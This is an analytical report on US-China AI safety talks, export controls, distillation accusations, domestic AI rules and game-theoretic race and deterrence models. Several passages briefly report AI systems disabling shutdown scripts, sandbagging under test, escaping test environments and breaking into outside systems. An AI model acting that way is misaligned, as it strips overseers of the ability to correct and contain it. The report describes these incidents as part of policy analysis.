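The contributors to the Singapore document include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, none of which had anyone among the IDAIS signatories. This is probably because of what the texts propose. The Singapore document describes itself as "not a policy document" and argues that competitors give up little or nothing by sharing safety research. The IDAIS statements would forbid certain systems and put companies under outside supervision. Support for the Singapore list therefore shows that rivals can agree on what to study, but not whether any of them would accept a limit.

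The listed contributors include people from a Chinese state research academy and from the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes, but nobody from the US government.

### Did the meetings influence governments?

One participant told DefenseScoop (2024) that without unofficial talks, AI would probably not have been on the list of results from Biden and Xi's Woodside meeting, because officials needed help with such a complicated subject. That is plausible, but the two governments might have included AI anyway, since Jake Sullivan had proposed an accord on AI and nuclear weapons five months earlier and China had just attended the Bletchley summit.

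MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official Geneva talks of 2024. If so, the groundwork was limited. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China center and has worked on the dialogue, calls the Geneva talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared".

The claim that unofficial talks contributed to the Lima consensus is stronger. Brookings lists agreements on keeping nuclear decisions under human control among the results of its dialogue with Tsinghua, and Jack Shanahan also credits years of quiet discussion. The timing fits, since the dialogue began five years before Lima. But the United States had adopted its own policy on human control in 2022, and Sullivan took the idea to Wang Yi directly. Unofficial talks could therefore have made a difference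 mainly in Beijing, perhaps by persuading Chinese experts that the proposal was not a trap. The two governments did not credit unofficial talks in their Lima readouts. Sun Chenghao of CISS, who would have reason to claim some credit for the center, attributes the consensus to the two presidents and calls unofficial dialogue a "supplementary channel".

Unofficial contacts also multiplied before the 2026 summits. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026) describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April, during which three American experts discussed loss of control with researchers, officials and companies. Think tanks held further talks before the Washington summit, and some staff of leading AI companies took part, according to a Financial Times report that Al Bayan published in Arabic. Participants named an early-warning channel as a possible area of agreement, and one of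 them gave the Trump administration a proposal for it. People familiar with the matter saw no sign that the proposal had made progress.

Within days, Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed such a channel, according to The Straits Times. The administration probably didn't need an outsider to suggest the idea in September, although the timing hints at outside influence and Chan's essay had recommended a hotline months before. An emergency line for AI was already under discussion at Woodside in 2023, and in May 2026 officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted them to revive the idea.

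It also adopted only the simplest part of what outsiders had recommended. Chan wanted regular exchanges about new risks in quiet periods so that the line would work in a crisis. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that the channel for now amounts to an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing group of technical experts.

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) lists three risks that the governments were reportedly considering for official talks in May: failures of frontier models, uncontrolled autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups. Unofficial delegates had worked on all three, but so had many other people. There seems to be no public evidence that the delegates influenced the governments, such as a draft that a ministry copied or an official's account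 of changing his mind after a briefing.

### Whom the participants speak for

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed the Beijing red lines, found "remarkable agreement" there. That is less surprising because people who accept an invitation to a meeting on extreme risks from AI probably already take those risks seriously. Six people signed all four IDAIS statements, and five of the 31 signatories in Venice worked for the two organisations that hosted the meeting.

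Yao and Xue Lan are eminent academics, but their signatures do not show that Chinese companies or regulators agree with them. People in the Chinese AI industry seem to see the risks quite differently. Executives and investors at leading AI companies told the Financial Times that their companies had no serious internal discussions of catastrophic risks. One executive said that Chinese developers generally expect the Americans to reach human-level AI first, and that whoever does so will have to answer the ethical questions. A person familiar with Chinese regulators' thinking said that strict controls would not serve a country that is still catching up.

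Chinese academics at state universities often need official permission to travel or to receive foreign delegations, so foreigners cannot easily tell whether a Chinese scientist is giving a personal opinion or one that a ministry has cleared. If a ministry had cleared a scientist to sign a joint statement, the signature would be weaker evidence of what the scientist believes but would better indicate what Beijing tolerates.

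Signing also carries few obligations. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines and its founder signed the Venice statement, but neither signature obliged the company to change how it builds models. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed in Venice and Shanghai, and his signatures did not bind Anthropic either.

The organisers have answers to some of these criticisms. Edelman says that the talks rest on mutual interest and do not require trust. Hass says that several rounds can seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot. Kelly and his co-authors argue that others will design the rules if Americans stay away. These are good reasons to hold the meetings, but they do not address how unrepresentative the participants are.

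The participants also cannot keep politics out of these meetings. After Amodei's September essay, Xiao told the Financial Times that Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed, because the essay suggested there was less room for cooperation than they had expected. So some of China's best-informed supporters of cooperation lost confidence just before the two presidents met.

These dialogues would be more informative if they included people who disagree with their premise, such as the Chinese executive who thinks the ethical questions are for Americans to answer. The joint statement would be shorter, but both governments would learn more from it.

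## What governments do while they talk

Throughout their talks, the American and Chinese governments have restricted each other's technology, accused each other of theft and expanded their military AI programmes. Both have also begun to address some of the dangers they discuss, but few of their measures bind the companies that build frontier models. Judging by this conduct, the main obstacle to cooperation is that each government fears falling behind the other or depending on it. Disagreement about whether the dangers are real seems to matter less.

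### How the chip controls work

In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that this was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The aim was to slow China's military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

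The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion such operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. Any AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a US licence for export to China.

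The first version of the rule also limited how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the bureau replaced that limit with one on performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area. The new limit also stops a company from selling many small chips that together do the work of a large one. The bureau extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to catch middlemen.

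In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have rationed AI chips for most of the world. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), but it kept the older controls on China.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies still had three ways to use computing power they could not buy, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). They could rent chips in another country's data centres, get chips diverted through a third country, or design their own and have a foreign factory make them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on 16 November 2026 that restricts all three.

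A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. That is 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that rented 700 H100s to customers from Beijing would be below the threshold, but if it shared work with a centre in Thailand that rented them another 100, the two together would be above it. The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

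The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting a thousand H100s in Virginia. It may also be open to legal challenge. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its authority, and it backed a bill in Congress to change that (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It now says its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies.

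The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China on AI safety, therefore also runs a department that helped write the newest restriction on Chinese AI. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Chip sales, smuggling and China's answer

In December 2025 Trump loosened American policy by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the level at which the controls begin. But Chinese customers have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to China's efforts to develop competing chips, according to Mint.

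On the day Trump announced the sales, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. American officials are also investigating a businesswoman tied to Megaspeed, an Asian data centre company, for possible chip smuggling. Bessent has blamed the Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

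China orders few chips legally, but smugglers can still find buyers. This is probably because Beijing wants Chinese companies to stop depending on Nvidia, while many of those companies still want the best chips they can get.

Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortage, which Alvin Wang Graylin calls "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But he says engineers spend a lot of time making models run on Chinese chips. He also found that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance.

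China can also deny the United States things it needs. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China's Commerce Ministry responded ten days later with new export controls, as Cui (2025) recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The controls covered rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, and some foreign goods containing small amounts of them. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, each government suspended its new measure. The two governments can therefore agree to mutual restraint, at least when it involves published rules whose effects exporters notice within weeks.

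Both governments are starting to place similar controls on models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's strongest models. In July, Chinese officials discussed export licences for advanced Chinese models with the companies that make them, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). China had new AI export controls by late October, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) says they do not mean the end of open-weight releases.

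### The distillation charges

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a company might send Claude a million programming problems through hundreds of accounts, save the answers, and train its own model to imitate them. The company never obtains the original model, but it can avoid much of the cost of research.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around American restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams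 of developers. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but do not accuse it of ordering them.

The advisory has at least one error. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out later in 2025. The error makes the document easier to dismiss, though it doesn't refute the main charge. The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That could make Chinese models unreliable in ways their developers don't know about, which is at odds with asking Beijing to cooperate on unreliable AI.

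China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson defends distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power and threatens countermeasures. The spokesperson also says American companies have distilled Chinese models. That comparison is weak because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to reuse, while the American companies' terms forbid what the six are accused of doing. Xinhua's report of the reply does not address the proxies.

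The same statement reaffirmed that China wanted the AI dialogue, and the New York talks took place 12 days after the American advisory. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consulting firm, told The Straits Times that later meetings could address distillation.

### Military programmes

On 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer will lead the command, which will have some of the powers of a separate armed service to develop and expand the use of drones and robots, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). It should start work in late 2027, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. Until then, an interim project will test autonomous systems in exercises "and, when possible,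 combat", and help decide which to buy in large numbers.

China's closest equivalent is probably the Information Support Force, which the Chinese military created in April 2024 to run the networks and data that AI-enabled units would depend on. Chinese military doctrine has called for "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019, and in September 2025 the army paraded land, sea and air drones through Beijing. China publishes less about its programmes than the Pentagon does, so comparing announcements probably overstates the American effort relative to China's.

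None of this strictly contradicts what Bessent said the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen, since a human can still approve what a drone does. But Hegseth's reason for creating the command was that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Once both armies have weapons that react within seconds, whichever side waits for human approval will be at a disadvantage, so the agreement will become harder to keep as these programmes succeed.

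### What China requires of its developers

China takes the dangers more seriously in its rules than its diplomats' silence in Geneva in 2024 suggested. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee TC260 released in September, describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of test environments to attack real systems. It calls for research towards agreed norms on catastrophic AI risks. It also makes innovation and development the first priority, and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

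The framework is guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express) that China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect its training data and algorithms, and may require security assessments before launch. The rules would largely not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

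China's rules for AI agents are getting stricter. A policy issued in May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the world's first.

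China also has voluntary commitments and testing bodies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions, began work in February 2025 and describes itself as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A year later CAICT, a state-backed testing body, added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

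The results are less impressive so far. In May, Concordia found that the frontier models it monitors were getting better at resisting misuse but not at avoiding loss of control. In August, according to The Standard, Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Anyone can download that model, so Beijing could not recall it.

### What American companies have promised

Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord has four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no legal duty.

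The companies set deadlines when they met Trump's AI task force on 3 December, as CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance.

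These dates make the accord easier to judge than most promises in this field. If Meta has hired no auditor by New Year's Day, for example, journalists can report it. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the accord names no government auditor or common testing method. Each company can therefore hire a lenient evaluator and still meet the deadline.

The United States also has a government testing body, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and directed more towards national security. One of the center's best-known reports found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may well be correct, but Chinese officials are unlikely to see the center as a neutral partner. A Chinese report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* criticises cross-border safety tests of frontier models for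 including only a small group of countries.

### Could parallel rules do the work of a treaty?

Each country could adopt similar rules for its own reasons, without negotiating. They already overlap in places, as the table shows.

| Measure | China | United States | What an agreement would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before public release | Partly binding | Voluntary, under the accord | Common tests and shared results |
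| Checks on models used only inside a company | Mostly guidance | Voluntary, under the accord | Assurance that the rival checks too |
| Reports of serious incidents to officials | Binding for major cybersecurity incidents | Binding for large developers in California | A duty to warn the other country |
| Slower frontier development | None | None | Each slows down only if the other does |

Parallel rules could achieve a good deal in the first three rows. If both countries required companies to report within 24 hours any agent that escapes a test, Washington would quickly learn that an American agent was loose in a Chinese network and could alert Beijing through the incident channel. No Chinese inspector would have to visit an American laboratory, and the American rule would protect people even if China ignored its own.

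Governments could also build trust by passing domestic AI laws, which is easier than negotiating a treaty. One writer in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an online discussion of Chinese policy, argues that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as California's would show Washington that Beijing was serious. A federal AI law in the United States would similarly reassure Beijing, since some Chinese experts have criticised the lack of one.

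But neither government is likely to impose a long delay on its own companies while the other country's companies keep working. Parallel rules are also easy to repeal, as Trump did with Biden's reporting requirements. They can replace the parts of a treaty that each country would want anyway, which are worth having, but those parts do not include a limit on the pace of development.

### Do export controls buy safety?

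The best American argument for the controls is that they give American companies time to test dangerous models. A rival with fewer chips can train fewer models and run fewer agents, so American companies can stop to test without losing the lead. The recent pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI show that some companies use time this way. The controls also make it harder for the Chinese military to get computing power for autonomous weapons.

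But the controls do not require anyone to use the time for safety. They predate the current alarm about AI agents, and their stated purpose was military. They may also have side effects. An essay in Lawfare argues that tighter controls make Chinese companies more dependent on state resources, and so more willing to serve the government's priorities. A company short of chips also has more reason to distil American models.

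Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University writes in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* that China suspects the US of using safety to lock it in second place. The controls add to this suspicion, which is understandable when Amodei's proposal to slow down also asks for tighter controls and the newest rule took effect on the day of a summit.

Washington restricted chip exports to China before its leaders said much about AI escaping human control, which counts against the suspicion that it invented the danger to justify the controls. China has kept talking through each new restriction, which suggests that the controls do not prevent modest cooperation. They are a much bigger obstacle to any limit on frontier models, because China, with fewer chips, would be promising to stay behind. Washington could test Beijing's sincerity by offering to relax a particular control in return for a particular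 safety measure. The Biden administration rejected such trades, and there is no sign that Washington has offered one since.

### Which obstacles matter most

Fear of falling behind explains more of what the two governments do than anything else. It fits the chip controls, China's drive to make its own chips, and the lack of any limit in either country on how fast AI is developed. Trump's willingness to sell H200s counts against this explanation. So does China's reluctance to buy them, since a government that cared only about speed would have taken every chip on offer. Beijing seems to fear depending on American chips more than it fears being a few months behind.

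The two countries also distrust each other, and the distillation charges have made this worse. Bresnick doubts that the incident channel will be much use, because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating in a crisis. But companies still use each other's technology. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform analysed the attack with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the more restricted American models were less useful.

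Both countries have become more secretive about their strongest models. Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to the model it withheld in April, according to Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*, and Chinese officials have considered treating leaks of model technology as a national security offence. But Chinese companies still publish models that foreign testers can examine, and TC260 published its framework in English and Chinese. Secrecy therefore gives the two governments little reason not to compare tests of released models, though it is a serious obstacle to agreements about what happens during training.

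A crisis over Taiwan could quickly end the talks, just when the incident channel would matter most. In ordinary times, the dispute does not prevent them. In December 2025 the United States announced an arms package for the island worth about $11 billion, and less than two weeks later China held large military exercises around it. Five months after that, the two presidents agreed to start the AI dialogue.

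Domestic politics helps explain why Trump has not offered a limit on AI. He has promised not to regulate it, his Treasury and Commerce departments disagree about chips, and American companies are divided. In July, dozens of startups asked the administration to be cautious about banning or strictly curbing foreign AI models, according to CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. American politics cannot be the whole explanation, because Xi has not offered a limit either, and he faces no election or opposition party.

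Both governments can control their AI companies when they want to, so private ownership of the models is a weaker obstacle than it first appears. Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models by order in June, and Beijing can summon its AI companies whenever it likes. But Manoj Harjani told The Straits Times that companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage, and they are largely missing from the official talks. The governments' problem is knowing when they need to intervene, because a model's developers will usually be the first to see it misbehave. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests, but officials still depend on companies to notice and report such incidents.

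## Game theory and crisis simulations of an AI race

Two governments that fear falling behind can end up in a race that both would rather avoid. In game-theoretic models, restraint becomes possible once both think racing is dangerous enough, but each must also trust the other to hold back. In RAND's crisis simulations, players acting as American officials have disagreed about whether to confront China or work with it, depending partly on how seriously they took the danger from AI itself.

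### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the United States and China are each trying to build superintelligence, and each must choose whether to go carefully or fast. Building it first and safely is worth 1 to a country. A safe win by the rival is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much a country minds losing. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one goes fast, it wins. The chance of catastrophe is 0.05 if both are careful and p if either goes fast.

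If e is 0.5, two careful countries each have an expected payoff of 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.7125. The other payoffs depend on p.

| What a country can expect | Formula | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 1 − p | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both careful | 0.7125 | 0.7125 | 0.7125 |
| Both racing | 0.75(1 − p) | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Being outrun | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If p is 0.2, racing is always the better choice for each country. It gets 0.8 instead of 0.7125 against a careful rival, and 0.6 instead of 0.4 against one that races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 0.6, although each would get 0.7125 if both were careful.

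If p is 0.4, a country should be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, since 0.7125 is more than 0.6, but it should race if it expects its rival to race. Mutual care is therefore stable as long as each side trusts the other. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

The game changes at the point where racing alone pays exactly as much as mutual care:

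1 − p = 0.95(1 − e/2), which gives p = 0.05 + 0.475e

The threshold is 0.2875 when e is 0.5. It would fall to 0.145 if the two countries credibly promised to share the benefits and e dropped to 0.2. It would rise to 0.525 if each country thought a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, which would make e 1.

Dialogue about risk can therefore help by convincing governments that p is above the threshold, but it has to convince both. If Washington thinks p is 0.4 and Beijing thinks it is 0.2, Beijing will race, and Washington will then race too. Existing estimates of the danger may not be high enough to meet the threshold. The median AI researcher and Geoffrey Hinton both put the danger at 20% or less, though neither estimate was specifically about a reckless race.

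Above the threshold, whether a country should be careful still depends on how much it trusts its rival. At p = 0.3, it should be careful only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will be. At p = 0.4 it needs to be 57% sure, and at p = 0.6 only 24%. The more dangerous both governments think racing is, the less reliable verification has to be.

Below the threshold, reassurance is useless by itself, because a country that knows its rival is being careful gains by racing. Verification can still help if it exposes cheating early enough for the rival to speed up too. At p = 0.2, the cheating country would then get 0.6 instead of 0.8, so a 44% chance of early detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating.

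These results depend on strong assumptions. The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first creates, so a country whose rival is already racing always gains by joining in. If a second racer made a catastrophe more likely, the country might not gain. With p at 0.4, it would stop gaining once the risk from two racers passed 0.6. The game also treats the countries as equals, but a careful American company with far more chips might still beat a reckless Chinese one.

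### The security dilemma

In the example, each player knows what the other stands to gain. Real governments have to guess, and their uncertainty can start a race even when neither wants one. Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe.

Suppose Washington builds a huge data centre in Nevada to find flaws in American software before hackers do. Chinese analysts can see the building and its power lines, and they know that the same chips could find flaws in Chinese software. Beijing then builds a bigger data centre, which Washington takes as proof that it was right to worry. With most AI, nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones, and RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the prisoner's dilemma is worst under these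 conditions.

Inspection could help, but it can also put the inspected country at risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who concluded that arms control is rare because inspectors tend to learn either too little to be reassured or so much that they endanger the country they are inspecting. The problem grows when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both are widespread. Katzke and Futerman conclude that controlling military AI in general is unlikely to work, but they are more hopeful about superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to be separate from ordinary AI and not yet part of the economy.

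That distinction looks weaker now than it did in 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and also use them to research the next ones. An inspector looking for the dangerous project would have to search inside some of the world's most valuable companies.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the model that most later ones start from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity (e in the worked example), which is how much a team minds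 another's success.

The results depend on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and on what the teams know about each other. Putting some values into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
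| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.2 | 0% | 72% | 35% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these cases more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, more information usually makes it more dangerous too. When every team has full information, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the level of enmity. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a rival it hates (e = 1) therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because it knows exactly how much caution it can take without losing the race. This is close to Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to gamble.

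The harmful information in the model is about who is ahead, and governments and investors already get much of that from public benchmarks. The model does not cover exchanges about how dangerous the technology is or what safety measures each side has taken, so its result is not necessarily an argument against US-China talks. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement. In the third row, where skill matters little and the teams hardly mind losing, openness cuts the risk by half.

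The number of teams is also hard to determine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 projects in 37 countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Few of these projects could build a frontier model. But a race between the United States and China is also a race among several companies in each country, so an agreement between the two governments would not reduce the number of teams to two unless each government could restrain its own companies.

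### Newer models

Abraham and colleagues work with the same ingredients as the worked example, and their title is a little misleading, because the race is a prisoner's dilemma only some of the time. In their model, A is the value of building AGI first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful country still beats a fast one, and c a cost to both if either goes fast. Racing always pays if:

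(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a fast one, the left side is 1.8. If both countries rate the shared harm from racing above 1.8, both being careful becomes stable, provided that each expects the other to be careful.

In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI, and both earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier if careful development earns more during that period. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, the net temptation to race for it counts only a nineteenth as much as the ordinary returns. At 50%, it counts equally. So if both governments still think the prize outweighs the danger, a limit will be harder to keep as AGI gets closer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to postpone limits. If they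 come to think the danger is greater than the prize, cooperation will get easier as AGI approaches.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. The question is how bad a catastrophe has to be, compared with the value of winning, before a state would rather pause. For two equally capable states, their formulas give:

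| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, luck matters little | 1.6 times the prize | 8.9 times |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, luck matters little | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |

The states are in a stag hunt between the two figures in each row. Below the lower figure they race, and above the higher one each pauses whatever the other does. Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as losing a contest for supremacy, so by this reasoning any government that takes a 15% risk of extinction seriously has a strong case for pausing. When one state is far ahead, the leader may instead pause out of fear while the laggard races to catch up.

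The model is more favourable to a pause than it appears, because its "moratorium" is a race without risk in which two states that both pause still end up with superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also describe the role of luck as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one side always wins. As evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, they cite Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked long before they wrote. The Chinese safety framework and the companies' own pauses in autumn 2026 are better evidence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

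Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions used to justify racing. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If it would, a rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished, and losing control of the system would be a disaster for its owner too. Even a successful project could destroy American democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over everyone else at home. A state that understood these risks would prefer mutual restraint.

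In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. (Their table seems to swap the last two.) A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, which is why they think imperfect verification would be enough. But this low threshold depends mostly on the payoff of 10. A government that doubted the danger would assign different payoffs, and in the worked example it could easily need 93% confidence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once he adds cumulative existential risk to a series of race games.

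*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people instead of the perfectly rational players these models assume. Participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants were not responsible for a country, so the size of the effect may not carry over to governments. But the result suggests that if export controls keep China behind, they may also make Chinese developers more willing to neglect safety, a risk that supporters of the controls seldom mention.

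### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that fear of a rival's superintelligence could keep the peace. In their view, a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so the state would disable the project rather than wait. If each side can do this to the other, neither has much to gain from making a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

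*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the attacks could escalate. A state might begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or chip supply chains. The closest precedents are attempts to stop nuclear programmes, such as American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

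In the worked example, p = 0.2 and one country races alone. Its rival can attack the project, with an even chance of success. Success returns both countries to careful development and failure changes nothing, but any attack might start a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. The threat of attack deters racing only if the risk of war is between about 6% and 28%. With no risk of war, the threat would deter nobody, because a racer who was caught would be back where it started. Above 28%, the rival would rather fall behind than attack, so the threat would not be credible. These figures are invented, like the rest, but they show that deterrence depends on the danger of war.

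Detection is the premise with the most support. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power. Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing. The public did not learn of OpenAI's September pause until the end of November. Spies may have known sooner, but a state that relied on satellite images could have missed both the pause and the work that led to it.

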